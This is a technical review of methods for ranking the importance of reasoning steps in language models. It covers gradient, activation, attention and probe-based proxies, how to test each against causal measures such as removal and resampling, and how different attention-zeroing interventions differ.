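Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measure movement from each token to the next. For every token $t$ and layer $\ell$, they compute the Euclidean distance from the previous token at the same layer, $\Delta^{\text{time}}_{t,\ell}$, and from the previous layer at the same token, $\Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,\ell}$. Their score, StALT, averages the distances between tokens and gives more weight to layers where the hidden state changes most:

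$$\text{StALT}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}w_{t,\ell}\,\Delta^{\text{time}}_{t,\ell},\qquad w_{t,\ell}=\frac{\exp(\Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,\ell})}{\sum_k\exp(\Delta^{\text{layer}}_{t,k})}$$

Because the weighting is exponential, a layer where the state moves by 15 gets about 150 times the weight of one where it moves by 10, so one or two layers can determine the score. The researchers leave out token-to-token changes at the embedding layer, where the token vectors enter the model, because these changes only reflect which token comes next.

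In reasoning models, StALT was higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This is consistent with the result for cumulative change, because StALT is an average per token and cumulative change is a sum over the trace, so a short trace can have a high average and a small total. The difference was clearest in mathematics and science, and weaker in subjects such as history and law and in models without reasoning training. In some cases, token count alone predicted correctness about as well as StALT, but for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, StALT still helped predict correctness among traces of similar length.

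Both studies score whole traces. A researcher could use the individual terms, such as $\lVert v_n\rVert_2$, to score parts of a trace, but predicting whether a trace succeeds doesn't establish which part made it succeed.

### Shifts after a removal

The third kind of activation change requires a second run. The researcher removes step $s$, feeds the remaining text to the model, and compares the activations of a later step $t$ in the two runs:

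$$\text{shift}(s\to t)=\lVert H_t-H_t^{\setminus s}\rVert_2$$

Here $H_t$ contains the activations of step $t$ in the original run, and $H_t^{\setminus s}$ contains them after step $s$ is removed. Because the text of $t$ is the same in both runs, its topic and style cancel out. The shift measures how much the model's processing of $t$ depends on $s$ when the rest of the text is fixed. Computing it takes one extra pass for each step removed.

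Removing a step also moves all later tokens to earlier positions, which may itself change their activations. Replacing the step with filler of the same length avoids this, and Nikankin and colleagues included such a replacement among their interventions on single steps. Even a large change in activations may leave the answer the same, because some changes don't affect which token the model writes.

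### Gradient influence between steps

A gradient estimates the effect of a change without making it. It measures how fast an output would change if an input changed slightly. Nikankin and colleagues use gradients to estimate the influence of each step on each later step:

$$I(s_i,s_j)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial\sum_{t\in s_j}p_t}{\partial E_{s_i}}\right\rVert_F$$

$E_{s_i}$ is the matrix of input token vectors for the earlier step, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gives to token $t$ of the later step. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. One backward pass, which works through the computation in reverse, gives the influence of every earlier step on one later step.

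Unlike an attention weight, this gradient reflects the whole network, including the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. But it measures only the effect of small changes, and it can miss influence on tokens the model predicts with high probability. The gradient of a probability $p$ with respect to the token's own score before the softmax is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. In the pens trace, the probability of the 8 is close to 1 after "4 x 2 =", so the gradient assigns little influence on that token to any earlier step, including s2, which supplied the 4.

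The text is also fixed, so the gradient can't reflect that a different plan in s1 would have led the model to write a different s2. The removal procedure partly makes up for this by following chains of influence. It has two stages:

1. Starting from the last step of the prefix, the shortened trace in which they look for the core, the researchers work backwards. For each step they have kept, they add the earlier steps with the most influence on it, until these account for a set share of the total. They try shares of 10 percent, 20 percent and so on, and use the lowest one for which the kept steps are both sufficient and attainable.
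2. They then test the kept steps for removal one at a time, starting with those that have the least average influence on later steps. A step that the model turns out to need goes to the back of the queue for another try.

Suppose a prefix has steps A to E and the share is 80 percent. D accounts for 60 percent of the influence on E, B for 30 percent, and A and C for 5 percent each, so D and B stay. A accounts for 70 percent of the influence on D, B for 20 percent and C for 10 percent, so A stays too, despite its small direct influence on E. The procedure drops C, which has little influence on any step that remains.

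### How much the ranking adds

The researchers compared this procedure with two others. One used Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose and rank the steps from the text, and the other tried removals in random order. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the steps in the prefix.

| Model | Problems | Gradients | Random order | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | HARP | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
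| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | HARP | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | HARP | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | HARP | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | HARP | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
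| OLMo-3-7B-Think | MATH-500 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

Random order does almost as well as ranking by gradients. Over the ten rows, gradients average 25.3 percent and random order 27.7 percent. For the 14-billion-parameter model on HARP, whose prefixes average about 60 steps, the core has about 17 steps with gradients and 19 with random order. Most of the reduction therefore comes from testing whether the model can do without a step, and the ranking adds only a little.

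For OLMo-3 on HARP, random order did better than gradient order, with a core of 24.1 percent against 26.3. But the paper's statistics on step labels put the core for that model and problem set at 20.1 percent, which would reverse the result, so this exception may not be reliable. Random order also uses more compute, because it skips the first stage and tests every step, which takes considerably longer. Gradients therefore remain useful for reaching a small core with fewer tests.

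Gemini's ranking did worse than random order by more than 5 points in all ten rows. Judging logical importance from the text is evidently a poor way to tell which steps the model doesn't need.

On MATH-500, two other ways of using gradients gave cores of similar size: multiplying the gradient by the input, and averaging gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

The results also apply to a selected set of traces. For the 14-billion-parameter model on HARP, 3,014 traces were correct on problems that needed reasoning. After the researchers deleted the steps that stated the answer or were enough to produce it, only 1,022 of these traces still reliably led to the answer. The rest may depend more heavily on a few decisive steps.

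### Step-Saliency

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, combine gradients with attention. For each layer, they multiply every attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, and average over the $H$ heads:

$$I_{t,k}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|A^{h}_{t,k}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L_t}{\partial A^{h}_{t,k}}\right|$$

$\mathcal L_t$ is the loss for token $t$, the negative logarithm of its probability, and $A^h_{t,k}$ is the attention weight on token $k$ when head $h$ helps to predict $t$. The product of this weight and its gradient is a first estimate of how much setting the weight to zero would change the loss. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of −0.4 scores 0.04. The smaller weight scores higher because the loss is more sensitive to it.

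This corrects a weakness of raw attention, which can be high for tokens whose value vectors hardly affect the output. However, the estimate is accurate only for small changes and treats each weight separately. If two heads supply the same information, removing only one may hardly change the output, even if removing both would change it a lot.

To score steps instead of tokens, the researchers rescale the scores for each token $t$ so that they sum to 1, then average them over every pair of tokens in the two steps. This gives a score for how strongly each step depends on each earlier one. The rescaling discards the overall strength of the dependence, so a token that barely depends on the earlier text counts as much as one that depends on it heavily. Because of the absolute value, an earlier token gets the same score whether it makes the later one more or less likely.

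Xu and colleagues compared the maps of right and wrong answers to the same questions. In the early layers of wrong traces, scores were concentrated on the current step and its neighbours, a pattern they call Shallow Lock-in. In the late layers, scores for reasoning steps fell faster than in right traces, and the closing text depended mostly on itself and the last few steps, a pattern they call Deep Decay.

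They then tried to counteract both patterns while the model was running. In the first quarter of the layers, they guaranteed earlier text a minimum share of attention. In the last quarter, they added the average value vector of each finished step to the hidden state at the start of the next step. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy rose from 54.9 to 66.7 percent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The gains were much smaller where the model was already accurate. On MATH-500, for example, accuracy rose from 94.3 to 95.6 percent. Applying the changes to a third or half of the layers instead of a quarter reduced the gains.

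These results are evidence that the models benefit from more access to earlier text. They are weaker evidence about the ranking of steps, because the method strengthens earlier text in general and doesn't pick out steps with high saliency. Xu and colleagues call the causal link between the saliency patterns and the improvement "suggestive rather than formally proved".

### Probes for importance

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. The researcher labels the importance of some steps by experiment and trains the probe to predict those labels, without assuming that important steps have a large change or a large gradient.

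Nikankin and colleagues labelled a step important if it was in the core and removable if the first stage of the gradient procedure had dropped it. They left out the steps removed in the second stage, which they considered intermediate in importance. The probe was a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and its input was the step's activations at all layers, averaged over the step's tokens. The training and test sets contained equal numbers of important and removable steps, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. The table shows the range of accuracy across the five models.

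| Method | HARP | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, step read after the question and earlier steps | 80.0–82.5% | 80.5–83.8% |
| Probe, step read alone | 56.7–72.7% | 57.6–75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, judging the text | at most 60% | at most 60% |
| Probe with context, labels from random-order removal | 79.6–82.6% | 74.9–80.1% |
| Probe with context, random labels | about 50% | about 50% |

Without the earlier text, accuracy fell by 8 to 25 points, depending on the model. This makes sense because "12/3 = 4" may be essential when it first appears but redundant when repeated.

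The control with random labels makes it unlikely that the probe succeeds by memorising examples. The original labels come partly from gradients, which depend on the model's activations, so the probe might have learned to reproduce the gradient ranking. But it was nearly as accurate in the control with labels from random-order removal, which doesn't use gradients, so it must have learned something about which steps the model can do without.

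The accuracies may be somewhat optimistic. The researchers split the data by step, so steps from the same trace could be in both the training and the test set, and they reported the best test accuracy reached at any point in training. They also left out the steps of intermediate importance, which makes the task easier.

The comparison with Gemini gives the probe an advantage, because the probe was trained on labelled steps while Gemini saw no examples. Gemini was also told to judge whether later sentences would still be logically supported without a step, whereas the labels depended on whether the model could still reach the answer. A capable model can often fill in a missing step even when later sentences logically depend on it. Classifiers trained on the text did better than Gemini, though not as well as the probe. A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain any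 information about the trace that isn't in principle recoverable from the text, but they can make that information easier to extract.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a 2026 workshop paper, trains probes to predict the importance of sentences as measured by resampling. It reports that the probes are reliably accurate and use many orders of magnitude less compute than resampling. Training a probe still requires resampled labels, so the reduction applies only after training. If the probe works on new problems, a researcher could rank steps while the model is running.

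How well a probe works depends on how rare important steps are. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 80 percent of important steps and 80 percent of removable ones. If a quarter of all steps are important, 57 percent of the steps it selects as important will be. If only 2 percent of all steps are important, that share falls to 7.5 percent.

That lower share is close to what Du and colleagues found when they defined a step's importance as its effect on the chance of an answer. They trained critics, which are language models with an added output that predicts this effect. One critic was built on Qwen3-1.7B, the model that wrote the traces. In responses with right answers to problems like those in training, only 8 to 16 percent of the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5 percent were consequential. In responses with wrong answers, 55 to 60 percent were. Critics built on larger models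 were hardly better overall. So the high accuracy of the removal probes may not carry over to other definitions of importance, even when the classifier can use a language model's activations.

Scalena and colleagues trained their probes to recognise whether the model had no answer yet, a provisional answer or its final one. For each step, the inputs were the activations at the last token of that step and of a few steps before it. On MATH-500, the probe signalled a final answer at exactly the commitment boundary in 27 percent of traces for gpt-oss-20b, 15 percent for gemma and 4 percent for Qwen3-14B. A late signal can still save tokens by stopping the model, but it doesn't identify the step that settled the answer.

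### Whether the model uses the information

A successful probe shows that a researcher can decode importance from the activations, but not that the model uses this information. For example, the activations at s2 in the pens trace probably encode that the step contains a new result. A probe can learn that steps with new results tend to be important, even if nothing in the model represents importance itself.

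Some findings by Nikankin and colleagues fit this explanation. Probes trained on one model's activations predicted which steps another model needed about as well as probes trained on the other model's activations. The signal isn't specific to the model that wrote the trace, and may reflect properties of the text that any capable model represents. Even probes trained on activations from a model with random weights predicted better than guessing, though worse than probes trained on activations from trained models.

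However, position and wording don't fully explain the signal. A regression on features such as a step's position, its length, how many numbers it contains and its similarity to earlier steps did much worse than the probe. The signal was also spread over many layers, and no single layer matched the full probe. Translating the weights of a simpler, linear probe into vocabulary entries produced no meaningful words, so it remains unclear what the probes detect.

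*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* argues that because probes can predict resampling importance, the measure probably reflects a property of the model's computation and not an artefact of the procedure. But a probe can also learn an artefact that is regular enough. For example, the filter for meaning leaves few usable samples for computation steps, which makes their scores less reliable. If this also biased those scores in a consistent direction, a probe could learn the bias just by recognising computation.

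Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activations. A researcher could edit a step's activations so that the probe classifies the step as removable, leave the text as it is, and measure whether later steps attend to the step less or the answer changes. The edit would have to preserve the step's content, since erasing the 4 from s2's activations would affect the answer whether or not the model represents s2 as important.

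## Testing a proxy against a causal measure

A proxy is worth using if it ranks steps much as a causal experiment would. To find out, a researcher runs the experiment on a sample of traces and compares the two rankings:

1. Choose the reference measure that fits the purpose, and estimate how noisy it is.
2. Compute the proxy for the same steps in the same traces, with the same step boundaries.
3. Compare the rankings within each trace, by rank correlation and by the overlap of the top few steps, and average the results over traces.
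4. Do the same for rankings by position, by length and at random.
5. Repeat the comparison on problems that played no part in choosing heads, layers or other settings.

### The reference measure and its noise

The researcher should choose the reference measure before looking at any correlations. Removal, forced answers and resampling can each rank a different step as most important, so trying all three and reporting only the best match would exaggerate how well the proxy agrees with the causal measure.

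Noise in the reference can hide sizeable changes between steps. Du and colleagues calculate that with 50 continuations at each point of a trace, comparing two neighbouring points reliably detects only changes of at least about 0.28 in the chance of an answer, if that chance is near one half. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 continuations per point. To reduce the noise, they assume that the chance stays level over stretches of the trace and jumps at a few steps. An algorithm finds the stretches, and the method pools the continuations within each one, so a stretch of 25 steps provides 1,250 continuations.

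In simulations, this method found 96 percent of jumps of 0.3 and wrongly marked a step in fewer than 1 in 2,500 traces where nothing changed. Testing each step separately found about 81 percent of the jumps and wrongly marked a step in 14 to 25 percent of the traces where nothing changed. However, pooling attributes a gradual change to a single step. When the chance climbed evenly over five steps, the method marked one of them in 81 percent of simulated traces. Signs of such climbs appeared in 2 to 13 percent of real traces, depending on the model and the answer tracked.

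Because the reference is noisy, even a perfect proxy wouldn't get a perfect score. Du and colleagues estimate the best achievable score, the noise ceiling, by using half of the continuations to predict the labels from the other half. For wrong answers, their critics picked consequential steps with 55 to 60 percent precision, close to the ceiling of about 61 percent, so there was little room to improve. For right answers, the critics' precision was 8 to 16 percent, far below the ceiling of 72 percent.

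Noise in the importance scores also limits how strongly a proxy can correlate with them. Suppose the scores from the two halves of the continuations correlate at 0.50. By the Spearman-Brown formula, scores from all the continuations would correlate at about 0.67 with those from a complete repeat of the experiment. A perfect proxy would then correlate with the scores from all the continuations at about 0.82, the square root of 0.67.

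More continuations don't help if the intervention itself changes how the model gets its answer. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers one digit at a time. When they changed a digit in one step of the written reasoning, the next result changed to match only 39 percent of the time on average. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it gave the original sum about half the time.

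The model may never have depended on those steps, but when Kang and colleagues let it continue freely, it openly corrected the error in 73 percent of a hand-labelled sample. For one of the steps, they also altered the model's internal state instead of the text. Altering layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the changed result, while altering earlier or later layers mostly didn't. They suspect the model relies on a step in an ordinary run but switches to another source once it has detected an error. If so, editing the text underestimates the step's importance. Additions this easy may exaggerate the problem, since the model may be able to do them without writing anything down.

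This is less of a problem for resampling because the model writes the replacement itself, in context. Macar and colleagues similarly attribute the weak effects of handwritten sentences, and of sentences taken from other models or contexts, to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites the inserted text.

### Rank correlation and overlap

Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, measures how well two rankings agree. If no two steps are tied, then

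$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_s d_s^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $d_s$ is the difference between the two ranks of step $s$. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones, and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Ranks are a better basis than raw scores here because attention weights and KL divergences are very uneven, and one extreme step could otherwise determine the result.

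The researcher should compute $\rho$ separately for each trace. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), which uses answer attention to help detect false answers, notes that the scores for a single trace can vary with its length and structure. Pooling steps from different traces can then make attention scores and effects seem to agree when they do not agree within any trace. Suppose the steps of a short trace have attention scores of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while those of a long trace have scores and effects one tenth as large. Within each trace $\rho$ is −1, but across all six steps it is +0.54.

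Rank correlation weights every step equally, which is a drawback if, as Du and colleagues found, few steps matter. If only two steps in a 100-step trace matter and the reference order of the other 98 is noise, a proxy can do no better than to rank those two first and order the rest at random. Its expected $\rho$ would still be only about 0.06.

So the researcher also needs to measure what share of the proxy's top $k$ steps are also in the reference's top $k$. For a random ranking of $n$ steps, the expected share is $k/n$. It's best to fix $k$ in advance, for example at the number of steps someone would inspect or remove.

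### The pens example

Suppose deleting s1 lowers the model's accuracy by 0.01, deleting s2 by 0.05, deleting s3 by 0.40 and deleting s4 by 0.00. For the s3 figure, we assume that the check in s4 only partly makes up for the absence of s3. The proxy scores are the invented ones from earlier.

| Step | Accuracy lost | Answer attention per token | Activation change | Forward attention, mean | Forward attention, sum |
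|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| s2 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| s3 | 0.40 | 0.035 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| s4 | 0.00 | 0.0125 | 9 | | |

From s1 to s4, the ranks by accuracy lost are 3, 2, 1 and 4, and the ranks by answer attention are 4, 3, 1 and 2. The squared differences are 1, 1, 0 and 4, which add up to 6, so $\rho$ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.40. The other correlations follow in the same way:

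| Ranking | All four steps | Only s1 to s3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer attention per token | +0.40 | +1.0 |
| Activation change | −0.40 | +0.50 |
| Forward attention, mean | | +1.0 |
| Forward attention, sum | | −0.50 |
| Latest step first | −0.20 | +1.0 |
| Shortest step first | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Four steps are too few to test a proxy. A random order of four steps gives a rank correlation of +0.40 or more in 9 of 24 cases, and a random order of three gives +1.0 in one case out of six. The example shows only how much a researcher's choices can change the result.

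One such choice is how to pool the attention. With the same weights, forward attention's correlation with the causal measure is +1.0 when the attention is averaged over later steps and −0.50 when it is summed. Dividing the average by the step's length gives a correlation of +0.50.

The comparison also depends on which steps are included. Forward attention has no score for s4, so its +1.0 can't fairly be compared with answer attention's +0.40. On the three steps that both proxies score, answer attention also reaches +1.0. Activation change rises from −0.40 to +0.50 on these steps, because leaving out s4 removes its worst error, which was ranking the check in that step first.

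The choice of reference ranking matters just as much. If we rank the steps by how much each raises the chance of 8 when the model is free to continue, the order is s1, s3, s2, s4. The rank correlation with this order is −0.40 for answer attention, down from +0.40, and −1.0 for activation change, down from −0.40.

Deleting s3 or s2 lowers accuracy more than deleting any other step. Answer attention ranks s3 and s4 highest, while activation change ranks s4 and s2 highest. Each proxy's top two therefore overlaps with the deletion top two in one step, which is the average for a random choice, even though the proxies' correlations have opposite signs.

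### Baselines and new problems

The last two rows of the table use no information from inside the model. Ranking the shortest step first beats answer attention on all four steps, and ranking the latest step first matches forward attention's perfect score on s1 to s3. If the same held over hundreds of real traces, a researcher would have no reason to compute attention.

A proxy can also beat position and still owe much of its agreement to it. A partial correlation estimates how much agreement remains when position is held constant:

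$$\rho_{xy\cdot p}=\frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xp}\,\rho_{yp}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xp}^2)(1-\rho_{yp}^2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the proxy, $y$ the reference and $p$ the position. If the proxy and reference correlate at 0.22, and each correlates at 0.40 with position, the partial correlation is only 0.07. The formula captures only steady trends, so it would miss, for example, a tendency for both the first and last steps to score high.

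*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) scores steps by multiplying each activation by its gradient, sets the relevant activations of the top-scoring steps to zero, and measures the loss of accuracy. To control for position, it compares this loss with the loss from control steps at matched positions in the same trace. The paper uses the scores only to choose candidate steps and takes its causal evidence from the intervention.

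Testing on new problems is necessary because a model has so many heads that some can match the reference by chance. Suppose a researcher correlates each of 1,920 heads with the reference on one trace of 144 sentences and keeps the best. Even if the heads' scores were independent of each other and unrelated to the reference, the best correlation would be about 0.29. Averaging each head's correlation over 20 traces before choosing would reduce this to about 0.06. Heads chosen with labelled steps, as in *ATTNPO*, therefore need a test on other problems. Du and colleagues tested their critics this way on AMC 23, a contest they had left out of training, and the precision held up at 55 to 72 percent for wrong answers and 18 to 29 percent for right ones.

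The data should be split into halves by problem. Two traces for the same problem often share numbers, plans and mistakes, so putting one in each half leaks information between the halves. This overlap also makes the uncertainty of an average depend far more on the number of problems than on the number of steps.

### Agreement in real traces

Bogdan and colleagues compared receiver-head scores with a resampling measure on their 20 traces. The resampling measure was a sentence's average absolute effect on sentences more than four places later. For each trace, they correlated this with the average attention the sentence received from the top 64 receiver heads. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.22 (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30), and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. Receiver-head scores had a similar correlation, 0.19, with a measure based on blocking attention.

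The agreement is consistent but weak. If both scores followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that about 18 percent of the proxy's top tenth were also in the reference's top tenth, compared with 10 percent for a random ranking. In a trace of 144 sentences, two or three of the 14 highest-scoring sentences would be among the 14 most influential. Noise in the resampling lowers the measured correlation, so the true agreement is probably somewhat better. Bogdan and colleagues argue that the proxy scores may still be useful because they take so little compute.

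The heads were chosen by kurtosis and not by their agreement with resampling, so the correlation is unlikely to come from a lucky choice of heads. Position is a more serious concern. Late sentences are close to the text that follows them, which could raise both the attention they receive and their measured influence, whatever they say. A partial correlation controlling for position would help to settle this. The 0.22 correlation is also with influence on later text, so it doesn't measure how well receiver heads find the sentences that decide the answer.

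JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tried the same methods on legal reasoning in a five-day project for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety research. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 92 fictional criminal cases, and other models reasoned about them before giving a verdict of guilty or innocent. In one case, the police find 47 grams of cocaine in the flat of a man who says he bought in bulk for his own use. The group focused on 18 ambiguous cases, each of which had received at least three guilty and three innocent verdicts in ten attempts.

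Unlike in mathematics, the sentences that most influenced the verdict under resampling were mostly recalled facts of the case, rather than plans or doubts. Attention went mainly to recent sentences regardless of their importance, and most of the important ones received less attention than average. The Pearson correlation between attention and importance was 0.23. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves, so the closeness to 0.22 is partly a coincidence. The figure also seems to come from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, for which the group resampled only five cases with 10 continuations each.

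They also checked answer attention by looking at where the sentence with the verdict attended. Except in a few hand-picked examples, it did not clearly attend more to the important sentences.

JeaniceK and colleagues also report very little overlap between the sentences that scored high on their different importance metrics. They judged this by eye on the samples they had examined closely, and they used a 70-billion-parameter model for resampling but an 8-billion-parameter model for removing sentences. The two models may depend on different sentences, so the finding is weak evidence that the metrics disagree about the same trace. The group contrasts its result with what it describes as high correlations in *Thought Anchors*, but those correlations were modest.

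In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they found most receiver heads in layers 19 to 31 of 32, but Bogdan and colleagues had seen no such concentration in the same model on mathematics problems. This difference supports testing heads on new kinds of problem.

No published study appears to rank the same steps by forward attention, answer attention and activation change and then test all three rankings by ablation. The court-case project comes closest, as it tests two of the three proxies against resampling. A full comparison would need to use one model and one set of traces, and either exclude the last step of each trace or report it separately. For now, claims that one proxy is better than the others rest on studies with different models, problems and definitions of importance.

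### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers asked whether attention weights explain a model's output before reasoning models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied smaller networks that read a text word by word and then used one attention layer to combine the words into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. They found that attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out. Shuffling the weights often changed the prediction little. They also constructed very different weights that gave almost the same prediction, and concluded that one shouldn't present the original weights as the reason for the prediction.

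Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the constructed weights didn't come from a trained model, because Jain and Wallace had altered them separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. They first tested whether attention mattered at all by fixing all the weights to be equal. On some datasets this hardly reduced accuracy, so there was nothing for attention to explain. They then trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. This was possible, but a simpler network that had to rely on the attention weights did worse with the new ones than with the originals, which suggests that the original weights had captured something real about the words.

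The same correlation test can be applied to reasoning steps, and the results so far are about as weak. Du and colleagues still cite Jain and Wallace to say that attention scores lack causal evidence. Mixed information is also still a problem. In the older networks, the vector for a word also contained information about its neighbours, so attention to a word wasn't attention to that word alone. Grouping tokens into steps removes the mixing within a step, but the vectors in step s3 still contain information from s2, so a head that attends to s3 may be using information from either.

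Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about multiple explanations is, if anything, stronger for reasoning steps. Nikankin and colleagues found small cores even with random removal, which suggests that a trace may have several sets of steps that are each enough for the answer. A proxy that misses one set may have found another. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights can also be adapted to steps by computing the proxy as if every token spread its attention evenly. The resulting ranking depends only on position and length, so a useful proxy has to beat it.

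The experiments with shuffled and constructed weights transfer less well. The older networks had a single attention layer close to the output, whereas a model with 1,920 heads has many routes for the same information to reach the answer. If changing the weights in a few heads leaves the answer unchanged, that is little evidence about the rest. But reasoning traces offer a better reference than Jain and Wallace had, because a researcher can have the model write a different step and continue from there, while leaving a word out of a film review often produces a text that nobody would write.

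## Zeroing attention at chosen layers: what to zero and how to measure the effect

Jain and Wallace altered attention weights and checked whether the prediction changed. In similar experiments on reasoning models, researchers set part of the attention computation to zero, often at only a few layers, and measure the effect on the answer. But "zeroing attention" can mean several interventions that test different things, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing which one the researcher used.

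### Masks, weights, keys and values

Suppose one head, at one token, gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three earlier tokens, and a researcher wants to remove the middle one. Masking sets the middle token's score to minus infinity before the softmax, as causal masking does for later tokens. The softmax then divides the other two weights by their sum, 0.7, which gives 0.71 and 0.29. Setting the middle weight to zero after the softmax leaves the others at 0.5 and 0.2. Zeroing the token's value vector gives the same output as zeroing its weight after the softmax, because 0.3 times a zero vector is zero.

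Zeroing a token's key makes its score zero, and since exp(0) = 1, the token still gets a positive attention weight. That weight depends on the other scores. Suppose the exponentials of three tokens' scores are 5, 3 and 2, which give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Zeroing the middle token's key changes the exponentials to 5, 1 and 2, and the weights to 0.625, 0.125 and 0.25. Exponentials of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give the same original weights, but zeroing the key changes them to 0.5, 1 and 0.2, which raises the middle token's weight from 0.3 to 0.59.

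| Intervention | Weights on the three tokens | Question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | |
| Mask the middle token before the softmax | 0.71, 0, 0.29 | What changes if the head can't read this token and reads the others more? |
| Zero its weight after the softmax | 0.5, 0, 0.2 | What does this token add if the other weights stay fixed? |
| Zero its value | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, but the middle token adds nothing | The same, for every token that reads it |
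| Zero its key | Depends on the other scores | No clear question |
| Zero the head's output | The head adds nothing | Does the model need this head? |
| Zero the layer's attention output | No head in the layer adds anything | Does the model need attention in this layer? |

Masking and zeroing the weight can have quite different effects. Let $a$ be the weight on the removed token, $v$ its value and $o$ the head's original output, before the output projection. Then

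$$\text{change from masking}=\frac{a}{1-a}\,(o-v),\qquad \text{change from zeroing the weight}=-a\,v$$

If the three values are the numbers 1, 4 and 2, the original output is 2.1. Masking the middle token changes it to 1.29, and zeroing its weight changes it to 0.9. If all three values are 2, masking leaves the output at 2, while zeroing the weight lowers it to 1.4. Masking therefore has little effect when the other tokens the head attends to carry much the same content.

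For attention sinks, masking changes the output more than zeroing the weight does. If 0.9 of a head's attention goes to a sink, masking the sink makes every other weight ten times as large. Zeroing the sink's weight hardly changes the output, because the sink's value vector is short.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found that blocking attention to the first token of a text did substantial damage whichever word was there. They had two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", and masked attention from the last token to the subject, here "Beats Music". The probability of the model's original completion fell by up to 60 percent, or up to 40 percent when they left the first token unmasked.

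The first token normally belongs to the prompt, so masking a reasoning step doesn't affect it. But a step can contain one of the secondary sinks that Wong and colleagues found, and masking that step may do damage unrelated to the step's content. Repeating the test with the sink tokens left unmasked would show whether this happened.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) measures how much one token depends on another by setting the second token's value to zero in all heads of a layer and measuring how much the layer's output changes at the first. It zeroes only the value because altering the token itself would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights. Geva and colleagues describe this as having the same blocking effect as their own masking. Both methods stop the second token's content from reaching the first, but only masking increases the attention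 weights on the other tokens.

### Removing a head instead of a link

Masking a step tests the link between that step and the tokens that attend to it, whereas zeroing a head tests a component of the model. Suppose that in the pens trace, a head at the answer reads the 8 from s3 and the word "dollars" from the question. Masking s3 removes only the 8. Zeroing the head removes both, so if the answer changes, the researcher can't tell whether s3 contributed to the change.

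Zeroing a whole layer's attention output is broader still, but a researcher can limit it to certain tokens. Geva and colleagues did this in GPT-2 at the subject's last token, across ten consecutive layers, and then did the same with the feed-forward blocks. They took the 50 vocabulary entries that scored highest from that token's hidden state and measured what share were related to the subject. Zeroing attention lowered this share by less than 30 percent, while zeroing the early feed-forward blocks lowered it by about 88 percent. The comparison helps show which kind of block supplies the information, but not which earlier tokens it came from.

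Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, compared masking an attention link with removing heads in the same model. Their model, Laya, reads a text, a question and several answer options, each with a name and a description. It scores each option at a marker token and doesn't write a reasoning trace. The researchers moved each name to another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name instead of the one with the right description. They then either masked attention from each marker to its option's name or removed heads by replacing their output with its average, a common alternative to zeroing it. They chose the heads on two sets of questions and tested them on two others.

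| Intervention | Followed the moved name | Correct with the original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Mask attention to the name, layers 14 to 17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Remove the 20 highest-ranked heads | 65.0% | 87.2% |
| Remove the 80 highest-ranked heads | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| Remove 80 random heads | 66.8% | 85.2% |

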